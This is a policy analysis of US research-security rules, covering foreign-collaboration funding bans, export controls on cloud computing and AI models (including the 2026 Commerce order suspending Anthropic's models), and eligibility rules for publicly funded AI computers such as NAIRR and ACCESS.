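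The 30 universities under review included Harvard, MIT, New York University and Georgetown, along with less obvious choices such as Portland State and Southern Illinois University, according to The National's *Pentagon orders security review of 30 universities into ties to foreign entities* (2026). DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon did not say why it chose these 30. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department had "zero tolerance" for partnerships that compromise national security, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026).

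In October, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported that institutions had cut links with foreign partners. This was to be expected, because American colleges and universities receive about $70bn a year in federal money, and few foreign partnerships are worth risking a share of it. A cancelled agreement is therefore weak evidence that the agreement was dangerous, and mainly shows that the government needs little legal force when funding is at stake.

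### What is in force in December 2026

The disclosure rules, NSF's ban on members of malign talent programmes and the Pentagon's funding ban all apply now. The other two measures are less settled.

NSF planned to start its ban in fiscal 2027, together with a new grant guide that it had released in draft in June. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* gave the intended start date as 1 October. On 4 December, *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) still described the restrictions as proposed. By then NSF had dropped some of its most controversial plans for grantmaking, leaving what McKenzie called a "watered-down version". That version kept limits on international partnerships, and research organisations were still asking for changes.

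Applicants may face the ban before it is final. *Research Security*, a University of South Alabama notice to its researchers, warned that NSF had already begun applying the restrictions in certain reviews of proposals and awards. Researchers under such a review can't easily tell whether an official is judging the project or applying a rule that is not yet final.

The budget office had also wanted its rule to take effect on 1 October. The public had posted nearly 49,000 comments by 8 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB proposes significant revisions to the Uniform Guidance for grants and agreements* (2026). The draft also covered diversity programmes, peer review and much else, so the total doesn't measure opinion about China. Congress then passed a stopgap funding law, which the president signed on 2 September. Section 157 of the law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), forbids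 the government to issue or finalise the rule, or a "substantially similar" one, through 11 December 2026.

That protection is about to run out. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported on 30 November that Congress would probably pass another stopgap lasting into February or March. But a new stopgap extends the block only if Congress includes it again, and *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, an appeal to voters, warned that none of the funding bills then proposed included it. NSF may also adopt parts of the rule in another way. In slides about its new guide, it said it had already incorporated some of the budget office's proposed revisions.

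### How a ban avoids the 1985 policy

A funding ban applies according to who funds the research and who the partner is, whatever the research is about. Unlike classification and export licensing, it does not require anyone to decide that particular information is sensitive.

The results stay open under the ban. If the professor in the example drops the colleague at Beihang, that colleague cannot help write the paper but can still read it on the day it appears and reuse its code. The ban also leaves the research exclusion in place, because the exclusion still applies when the government limits who takes part.

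It is doubtful that this complies with NSDD-189, because the directive's protection for the "conduct" of research arguably covers the choice of collaborators. A defender could reply that the government is only declining to pay, and that universities can refuse the grant. The Pentagon's ban falls under the directive's exception for statutes, because Congress ordered it.

The other two bans have less support from Congress. The budget office relies on its general power over grant management and models the bans on the law that bars NASA from bilateral work with China. That law, which was at issue in Anming Hu's trial, covers only NASA and the White House science office, and only bilateral projects. The SAFE Research Act would have denied federal grants to researchers and institutions with broadly defined ties to "hostile foreign entities", but Congress left it out of the final defence authorisation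 act of December 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Five months later the budget office proposed a similar restriction by regulation.

A conflict with NSDD-189 would not by itself invalidate the bans. The directive is a presidential policy that a later president can set aside, and it gives researchers no obvious right to sue.

### The case for the bans

The House Select Committee on China has done the most to document the problem. In its September 2025 report, the committee counted about 1,400 papers, published over two years, that acknowledged Pentagon funding and had Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations linked to China's defence research and industry. One scientist at Carnegie Science in Washington had worked on Pentagon-backed projects while holding appointments at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of its institutes in Hefei. The US Navy,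 the Army and NASA had funded research on high-stakes decisions under uncertainty by researchers from Arizona State and the University of Texas and colleagues from Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. The committee thought that work had uses in electronic warfare and cyber defence.

An earlier report, from September 2024, examined the joint institutes that American universities ran in China. Georgia Tech gave up its Shenzhen institute, whose Chinese partner, Tianjin University, had been on the Entity List since 2020.

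These examples show that the Pentagon was helping to pay for joint work with institutions that another part of the government had flagged, a failure of coordination that disclosure had not fixed. Like the earlier counts of joint papers, they do not show what China gained. The committee's estimate of more than $2.5bn is the total value of the grants that the papers acknowledged, and only part of that money can have gone to joint work. The bans also fit the examples imperfectly. If Shanghai Jiao Tong is on none of the lists as a university, NSF's rule would have removed only one of the two Chinese partners from the decision-making project.

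The House Select Committee on China recommended that the Pentagon stop all research collaboration with entities that are blacklisted or "known to be part of China's defense research and industrial base", according to *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*, a news story reposted by AM 920 The Answer. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the audits in its *Pentagon Right to Order National Security Audits of Federally-Funded Research at Universities* (2026) and argued that universities that repeatedly ignore security guidelines should face real consequences.

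The FBI is more specifically worried about part-time posts. R&D World reported that talent programmes let people keep their American jobs, and with them their access to unpublished data and methods. This argument is stronger than the one based on the number of papers, because it concerns what colleagues share before publication. It supports NSF's rule on outside appointments better than it supports a ban on co-authors.

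Lists also have practical advantages. A university can check a name in minutes, whereas a reviewer who weighs one scientist's contacts has to guess at intentions. A rule about institutions also applies to every American researcher, which partly answers the complaint that the China Initiative singled out people of Chinese descent. It can still affect scientists of Chinese descent more, because they are more likely to have colleagues at the listed universities.

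### Objections and replies

Chinese critics object that NSF has borrowed lists drawn up for other purposes. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, pointed out that the Pentagon's Section 1260H list mainly keeps companies out of military supply chains, and that the telecoms regulator's list keeps certain products off the American market. Neither was meant to govern joint research. NSF answers that the government has already found the behaviour of all these entities serious enough to restrict, and that following the Pentagon's approach makes rules more consistent. The critics are right about those two lists, but their objection does not apply to the Section 1286 list, which the Pentagon compiled to protect research.

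American scientific societies complain more about the bans' bluntness. FASEB's *Washington Update*, from a federation of biology societies, urged NSF to use targeted, risk-based measures that leave open and reciprocal collaboration alone. NSF considers that it has tried this, and wrote that mitigation was "not sufficient" for projects with listed entities. But the reason it gave was that the entities were on the lists, and it cited no case of something harmful getting through a TRUST review. Unlike the Corson panel's criteria, the bans apply regardless of subject, so an earthquake study with Sichuan University is treated the same as one on missile guidance.

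NSF's letter also leaves "research collaboration" undefined, according to the law firm Steptoe in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*. The term could mean a joint grant, a shared dataset, or a few emails that earn someone co-authorship. A false certification may lead to penalties under the False Claims Act, the civil law against defrauding the government, which treats reckless false claims as knowing ones. The argument about timing that won Franklin Tao's appeal would not help, because researchers sign NSF's certification when they apply. Universities will probably tell staff to avoid doubtful cases, as many scientists did on their own after 2018, though better drafting could solve much of this problem.

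Critics of the audits told Times Higher Education, in *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* (2026), that the "steady erosion" of research ties hurts both countries. Supporters can answer that researchers may still do the work, just not with taxpayers' money, and the budget office expressly allows recipients to collaborate abroad with non-federal funds. That is a fair reply for a theorist with a private grant. It helps much less in a laboratory where federal grants pay for the students, the instruments and part of the building, because someone would have to show that none of that money had supported the foreign project. NSF's rule on outside posts and support would apply to the laboratory's senior researchers whoever paid for the collaboration.

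## 2022 to 2026: export controls reach remote computing and AI models

A funding ban does not stop anyone from renting a computer or paying for access to an AI model, and for a long time export controls did not either. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI models. It has tightened the restrictions several times to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But under the bureau's published advice, a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could use them over the internet.

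### Why renting a computer was not an export

In October 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security received a letter about companies that had begun selling computing capacity, which customers could use to store data or run programs. The bureau (2009) replied that this was a service and that the export regulations did not apply to it. The regulations cover goods, software and technology, and a provider that runs a customer's calculation sends none of these abroad. If the customer uses the rented servers to pass controlled technology to somebody overseas, the customer is the exporter. DeButts (2014) explained that the provider does not have to monitor how customers use its machines, but is still responsible for any misuse it knows about.

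The bureau applied the same logic twice more. In 2011 it considered foreign technicians who maintain a provider's servers. Burns (2013) told a meeting of research universities that these technicians were no problem, because a provider that is not an exporter does not export to its own staff. But Export Law Blog, in *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), found the logic of the first opinion hard to reconcile with normal export concepts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) then considered online shops whose customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it, and kept its earlier view. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the resulting position is that there is no export if foreign users cannot download the software and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

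This reasoning works well for secrets stored on a server but less well for AI, because a company that rents thousands of chips for a few months can leave with a trained model, which is all it wanted from them.

Many members of Congress see this as a gap. The U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed on 12 January 2026, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled items. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), one supporter said the aim was to stop China from renting what it is not allowed to buy.

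The bill is broader than some of its supporters suggested. Representative Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it concerned people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text that passed names no countries. It covers access by any "foreign person" over a network, from a different location than the item, if the Commerce Secretary decides the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would allow a future Secretary to restrict, for example, an Indian doctoral student in Ohio who logs in to a supercomputer in Illinois, though it would not impose that restriction itself.

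Two senators from each party introduced a companion bill, also called the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in December 2025. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026. A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026. It would allow, but not require, cloud companies to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

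### The 2025 control on model weights

The Biden administration tried to control AI models directly in its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It also added the first American export control on model weights.

The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Officials used this number as a stand-in for capability because there was no agreed test of which models were dangerous. It is a rough measure, since a developer with better methods can build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

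According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the control would have barred anyone from exporting the weights of a model above the threshold to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could have stored them, in data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models were exempt, however powerful, because nobody can control the spread of a file that anyone may download. The exemption protected most academic interpretability work, which relies on such models, but it also meant that the rule could not restrict a dangerous model once its developer had published it.

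The rule covered copies of the weights, so it would not have stopped a foreign customer from using a model that stayed on an American server. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to JD Supra (2025). On 13 May the Trump administration announced it was dropping the rule, which the bureau called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation. Seven Republican senators had argued that it would drive other countries to cheap Chinese alternatives. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026.

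### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

A year later, the same administration went further than the rule it had abandoned. Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, announced two models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted, offered to a smaller group of customers.

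Officials then learned that an Amazon researcher had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help someone carry out cyberattacks. Reddie (2026) wrote in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive had passed the report on.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to export either model or to give any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not permanent residents.

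Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the threat. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing the problem down, and reviewers at the National Security Agency had reportedly raised concerns as well.

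Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company said it could not block only foreign persons at such short notice. Reddie notes that a complete shutdown may also have suited the company politically.

Lutnick partly relented in a second letter on 26 June, which exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, apparently because the government trusted known organisations more than it trusted the safeguards.

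On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to work with it on how to release current and future models. Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

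### The legal grounds

One of the two authorities Commerce cited is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could plausibly be one. But the Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify such an item. Commerce had also never treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

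Commerce also relied on a regulation that lets the bureau inform a company that it needs a licence if the bureau sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce regularly sends these "is informed" letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the concern some basis in fact. That might have justified cutting off users in the listed countries, but it does not explain why a Canadian programmer or a German engineer in California needed a licence too.

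Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce had to show that using one over the internet amounts to receiving it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that it does. For people inside the United States, the deemed export rule requires a release of technology or source code. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, design or code. The bureau itself said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

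Commerce's best counterargument is based on distillation, which means training a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access starts to look like a slow transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes recover source code from it. This is a persuasive reading of the existing rule but less reassuring as policy, because distilling a valuable model may be much more practical than reverse engineering a program.

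Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another route, under which some individual answers might count as technology if they contain the information needed to make a controlled item. That would fit an answer with working details of a weapon far better than a summary of a novel, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole.

The essay also makes a weaker argument on Anthropic's side, that Fable 5 might escape control because the regulations exempt software that its maker has widely disseminated. This would be difficult to win alongside the argument about release, which assumes that customers receive only answers, because if so, Anthropic has not disseminated the software to them.

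A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, weakens the government's position. Its sponsor told the House in January that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". If so, in June Commerce claimed a power that Congress was still deciding whether to grant. But statements by supporters of an unfinished bill do not settle what an older law means, and another member said only that the law did not cover remote access "explicitly".

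The order was easier to justify for Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Some of them work directly with the weights, and the essay accepts that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology.

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company and Anthropic customer, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company employed developers in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

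Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said every company building on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption. The case ended without a final ruling, as did the encryption cases of the 1990s, when the government changed its rules before the courts had finished. Commerce could send a similar letter again, and the recipient would have no precedent to rely on.

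### What happened to outside researchers

The only documented effect on researchers is in computer security. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, but they did not measure the harm.

There is no public record of how the shutdown affected university alignment researchers or foreign governments' testers. Anthropic reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. The institute's British staff are foreign persons under American export law, so the order, as written, applied to them. Anthropic has not said whether they kept any access after 12 June. The exemption of 26 June may not have helped them, since the partners Anthropic described were American organisations.

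Anthropic's foreign employees lost lawful access to both models for two weeks, and to Fable 5 for longer. Some of them presumably do safety research, but the company has not published an account of what work stopped. An 18-day interruption is unlikely to ruin a year-long research project, but it could matter much more to testers with a deadline, such as those who check a model's safeguards just before or after its release. In this case, the order cut off foreign testers' access to the model just when officials had heard that its safeguards might be faulty.

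### Nationality as a filter for a remote service

The order was supposed to separate foreigners from Americans, but it did not do so for even a day. AI companies sell access through accounts, and they can tell little about anyone's citizenship from an account. A business may use one account for thousands of employees, build the model into a product for its own customers, or run software agents that send requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that foreign staff might be reaching the model indirectly in all these ways. Given several months, a developer could ask individual users for passports, but it would have to rely on its business customers to check everyone else.

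Nationality was also a poor guide to who posed a danger. A technique for bypassing a model's safeguards works for whoever knows it, including American criminals. A foreign intelligence service can use a stolen account or recruit someone with the right passport. The commitments that persuaded Commerce to lift the order concerned monitoring, reporting and cooperation over releases, which apply to all users regardless of citizenship.

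The government used an export letter because it wanted to act quickly, and Just Security suggested that without broader safety rules for AI, Commerce might have no option except private, one-off directives. The letter took both models offline the same day. But an emergency shutdown did not require a nationality test, and the letter left people guessing about its real purpose. Some suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

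Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Mayer Brown suggested a more modest improvement within existing law, with the bureau publishing technical criteria for the models that worry it so that developers would know in advance which ones might need a licence.

A nationality rule would cause smaller practical problems on a publicly funded computer. Its managers deal with hundreds of research teams, not hundreds of millions of customers, and they usually know who has an account and where that person works, so they could enforce the rule without shutting out everybody else. But the government would also face far less pressure to reconsider a rule that affected only foreign academics. The June order cut off American businesses as well as foreigners, and one of those businesses was in court within two weeks.

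### Restricting companies by headquarters

Commerce has since returned to controlling chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim Bureau of Industry and Security rule in force since 19 November, concerns data centres that rent computing power to organisations headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter who knows that advanced chips are going to such a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if the centre provides those customers with more than a set amount of computing power.

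The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres count together towards the limit. A data centre that passes the limit after buying its chips also needs a licence, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get one. Systems that recommend products or posts on online shops and social media are exempt.

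The bureau had tested a lighter version of this approach in January. Under licence conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), exporters of certain chips had to show that the recipient would screen its remote users. They also had to list any remote users that were located in any of eight countries, including China and Russia, or had a parent company there.

The November rule avoids the legal weakness of the June order. The bureau attached the restriction to the sale of the chips, which it has clear power to control, so it did not need to declare that remote use is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old cloud opinions without entirely overturning them. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals open to challenge. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that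 the bureau issued the rule without first asking for public comments. Companies may comment until January.

A test based on headquarters restricts researchers much less than one based on citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works for a British university is not an organisation based in China, so the rule should not affect that person's access to a British machine. Even a university in Beijing could rent a modest number of chips for a safety project, provided that the data centre's other customers did not take it over the limit. The rule also suits its purpose better, since training a leading model takes computing on an industrial scale. It does little to prevent the misuse of a finished model, which takes far less computing.

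### Vetting individuals

An AI company has far fewer foreign employees than customers, but some of those employees can see or copy the model weights. In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) propose that American AI laboratories vet staff by individual risk instead of excluding foreigners as a group. They argue that this would let the laboratories keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security.

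Lutnick's letter of 26 June was a step in this direction, because it let foreign employees back in based on their employer. Individual vetting would go further and could also catch risks that a nationality rule misses, such as an American engineer's large debts or hidden foreign contract.

Like the loyalty checks that the Deemed Export Advisory Committee proposed in 2007, employee vetting is limited by how hard it is to judge loyalty. A trained spy may have a cleaner record than an honest scientist with relatives in Shanghai. Vetting therefore works best alongside limits on what any one employee can copy, regardless of nationality.

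It also takes time and money for each person, so an AI company can afford it for the engineers who handle its weights but not for all its users. Public computing programmes fall between these two cases. They already review applications from named researchers who describe their projects, so they could look more closely at the few who ask for unusually large amounts of computing or for access to sensitive models.

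## Who may use publicly funded AI computers

Logging in to a computer remotely is not ordinarily an export, so the agencies that fund shared AI computers are largely free under export law to choose their users. The main American programmes choose users mostly by where they work. A Chinese citizen employed by an American university can usually get an account on NAIRR, while a British citizen at a British university cannot. Operators of other systems check a researcher's institution against government lists or turn away citizens of a few sanctioned countries. Senators have proposed adding criteria based on employer and nationality.

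### Where a researcher works

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and had supported more than 800 research projects by the time NSF announced a permanent operations centre for it. NSF awarded $35m over five years, or $7m a year, to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The operations centre will build a single portal, support users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. It is a modest version of the original plan in the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), which proposed $2.6bn over six years, most of it for computers and data, with $55m to $65m a year for the operating body.

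NAIRR pools machines that universities and federal laboratories already run. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five university systems that together have about 1,360 Nvidia H100s or closely related chips. The largest, Vista in Texas, has 608. Other programmes also allocate time on some of these machines, so NAIRR's users get only a share. The cloud services that Nvidia, Amazon and Google had contributed were on pause in January 2026.

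Applicants for a full project write up to three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. Successful teams hear within three months and have a year to use their computing time. Requests vary widely in size. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample application for 50,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. That is about six chips running non-stop for a year, far too little to train a leading model from scratch. The application also asks for 25,000 hours on another kind of AI processor. The Nobel laureate David Baker's group received 5,000 hours on a Texas machine, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Another sample application asks for no chip time, only $16,000 of access to an OpenAI model.

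Under the January 2026 rules, everyone who uses NAIRR, not only the project's leader, must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Citizenship matters only for a few of the machines. The rule for research projects concerns the organisation's location, so an employee of an American university who is abroad for a term may still qualify. Teachers and students who use NAIRR for university courses must themselves be in the country.

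In Britain and the European Union, eligibility also depends first on location. Britain's AI Research Resource, built around the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, serves researchers and companies based in the UK. The EU and partner countries buy and run supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC. Its 2021 regulation opens the machines to users who live, are located or are established in an EU country or in one associated with certain EU research programmes. Britain joined one of those programmes, Horizon Europe, in 2024, so a British academic can normally apply to use both systems. A researcher in America or China would normally need a partner in an eligible country to lead the project, and individual calls for proposals and machines may add conditions for collaborators.

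### Which institutions a researcher belongs to

ACCESS, the network through which NSF shares university supercomputers, is more open than NAIRR to people abroad. Only a researcher based in the United States may lead a project, but under ACCESS policies in force in May 2026, the leader may add colleagues from other countries. US researchers must make a substantive intellectual contribution, and the leader may not act as a proxy for a foreign researcher.

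The network tightened these rules after a notice from NSF. ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) announced on 24 September that every user needed an institutional affiliation and a matching email address. Retired and self-employed researchers lost eligibility, even as members of someone else's project. An American who does alignment research alone on a private grant therefore can't use the network, while an employee of a foreign university can.

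A week later ACCESS (2025) added that users "must not be associated with" any of five lists:

- state sponsors of terrorism
- the Commerce Department's Entity List
- the Pentagon's Section 1260H list
- the Pentagon's Section 1286 list
- a 2021 executive order on Chinese defence and surveillance companies

ACCESS also began closing existing accounts that broke the new rule, but its policies do not define "associated". Someone employed by a university on the Entity List is plainly covered, while a former student or a regular co-author may not be. The terrorism list is harder to apply because it names countries. An Iranian doctoral student at an American university is barred if citizenship counts as an association, but may have an account if the word means working for the Iranian government.

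Project leaders have to resolve such cases. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* makes them responsible for ensuring that their users are not subject to any research security prohibition defined by NSF or another federal agency. NSF can therefore restrict who uses the machines without ACCESS changing its list, and NSF's proposed ban on collaborating with listed entities may apply to users this way.

### Nationality at the Energy Department's laboratories

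The Energy Department runs much larger computers than the university centres do. Its rules refer to nationality more often, but few of them exclude people solely for being Chinese citizens. The 2024 version of the *Appropriate Use Policy* of NERSC, the department's computing centre at Berkeley, generally permits foreign nationals to log in from the United States or abroad, but warns that federal regulations may exclude citizens of sanctioned or embargoed countries and affiliates of restricted organisations. The *Appropriate Use Policy* of NLR, an energy laboratory in Colorado, is similar.

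The *ExCL User Agreement*, which covers a small system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, denies access to applicants from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, but does not list China. It also forbids anyone else to use the system on behalf of those applicants.

The Energy Department's newest platform, the American Science Cloud, is harder to get into. It gives researchers access to the supercomputers, data and AI models that the department is connecting for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Users can send jobs to the large machines at Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Argonne and reach commercial AI models through a gateway, as Childers (2026) explained to physicists in May in *Intro to AmSC for HEP*. At that point, only staff of the department's own laboratories could log in.

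The service has since opened a little. In September, American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* limited access to teams that were in the first phase of the Genesis funding competition and had approval to use the model gateway. According to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026), the first funding round covered 342 organisations, including universities and companies. An alignment group outside those teams cannot simply apply for computing time, as it could to NAIRR.

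Outside collaborators also face "rigorous vetting and authorization procedures" under the executive order and must comply with classification, privacy and export-control law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes "Genesis Mission" to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the order requires "uniform and stringent" processes for access to data. These general requirements leave officials to decide how much a person's nationality should count.

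The case for caution is stronger for the Department of Energy's planned AI platform than for a university machine. The department's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes plans to train scientific models with hundreds of billions to a trillion parameters, or weights, and to work in open, restricted and classified settings. The plans also mention "international stakeholders" among those the platform should serve, so the department has not ruled out foreign users.

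### A Senate bill and a senators' letter

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act*, a 2026 bill sponsored by two senators from each party, would establish NAIRR by statute. Much as now, users would have to be based in the United States and, apart from some government staff, affiliated with an eligible organisation. The bill would exclude anyone employed by, or authorised to act on behalf of, China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the countries on an existing statutory list. NSF's director would have to ensure that users met this condition.

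The exclusion would affect few people, because researchers in those countries would already fail the location test. It would mainly exclude visiting researchers who keep a job in one of those countries and American academics who hold a second post there. A Chinese citizen employed by an American university would remain eligible unless they acted for the Chinese state. The bill does not specify whether a professor at a state university is "employed by" the state, which matters a great deal for China, where the leading universities are public. The second part of the exclusion would be difficult to enforce, because anyone secretly working for a foreign government would deny it on the application.

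In a letter dated 13 January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and 11 other Republicans asked Energy Secretary Chris Wright for a much broader policy. It would stop the national laboratories from giving Chinese nationals access to any site, information or technology. MeriTalk reported that the letter singled out the Genesis Mission. Todd Young, the bill's lead sponsor, signed the letter, although his bill would let most Chinese citizens at American universities keep using NAIRR.

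The senators noted that the laboratories had approved 3,200 Chinese nationals for access to sites and projects in fiscal year 2024, which they said was more than the department could vet. They also argued that vetting cannot solve the problem, because Beijing can pressure someone who had no government ties when the laboratory checked. The second argument is stronger, since no background check can rule out later coercion. But it applies equally to American citizens with close relatives in China, whom the ban would not cover. If the laboratories read "Chinese nationals" literally, they would also have to exclude permanent residents, whom export law treats like Americans.

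The evidence on what China gained is thin. The 3,200 figure counts approvals, not computer accounts, and includes no information about misuse. MeriTalk also cited a private intelligence report that 162 Chinese nationals who had worked at Los Alamos moved to Chinese universities and research institutions between 1987 and 2021. That is fewer than five a year, and a list of returning scientists does not show what knowledge they took or whether any of it was secret. The FBI has opened several espionage investigations connected with the laboratories. These are more directly relevant, but opening an investigation does not establish that espionage occurred.

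The laboratories had not added the ban to their published computing rules by the summer. NLR's policy still generally permitted foreign nationals in July, and in a May addendum ALCF (2026), Argonne's supercomputing centre, still told project leaders to handle "foreign national approvals" for their teams.

### What the project is about

Programmes also judge the research itself, mainly on merit and openness. NAIRR's reviewers ask whether a project fits the programme's focus areas, whether it is feasible and ready to start, and whether the team needs and can use the computers. Their published criteria do not include the risk of misuse. Applicants must declare restrictions such as export-controlled code or private health data, which helps the operators choose a suitable machine.

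Alignment research fits NAIRR's focus areas well. The 2024 call reproduced in ALCF's *NAIRR Program* listed "AI safety" as a subject. The current list no longer has that phrase but includes AI interpretability, security and trust. ACCESS accepts any field, from physics to the arts, and its reviewers examine larger requests more closely. The smallest projects need only an abstract, and a panel that meets twice a year reviews the largest.

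NAIRR requires users to make their results openly available, and ACCESS does not support proprietary or confidential work. These conditions exclude secret projects, including some that a government might want to hide, but they do not screen projects for danger. They may also turn away careful safety researchers. A team that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge may need to withhold its questions and answers, but NAIRR's general rules seem to require the team to share them.

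### Five researchers on one team

Suppose an alignment team has five members. An American professor leads it from a US university, which also employs a postdoctoral researcher who is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence. A visitor is spending a year in the professor's laboratory while on leave from, but still employed by, a Chinese university on the Entity List. The other two work abroad, one at a British university and one at a Chinese state university that is not on any American list.

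| System or proposal | US professor | Chinese postdoc in the US | Visitor from listed university | British academic | Professor at unlisted Chinese university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Yes | Yes, except on a few machines | Unclear | No | No |
| ACCESS | Yes, and may lead | Yes, and may lead | No | Yes, as a collaborator | Yes, as a collaborator |
| NERSC | Yes | Usually | Probably not | Usually | Usually |
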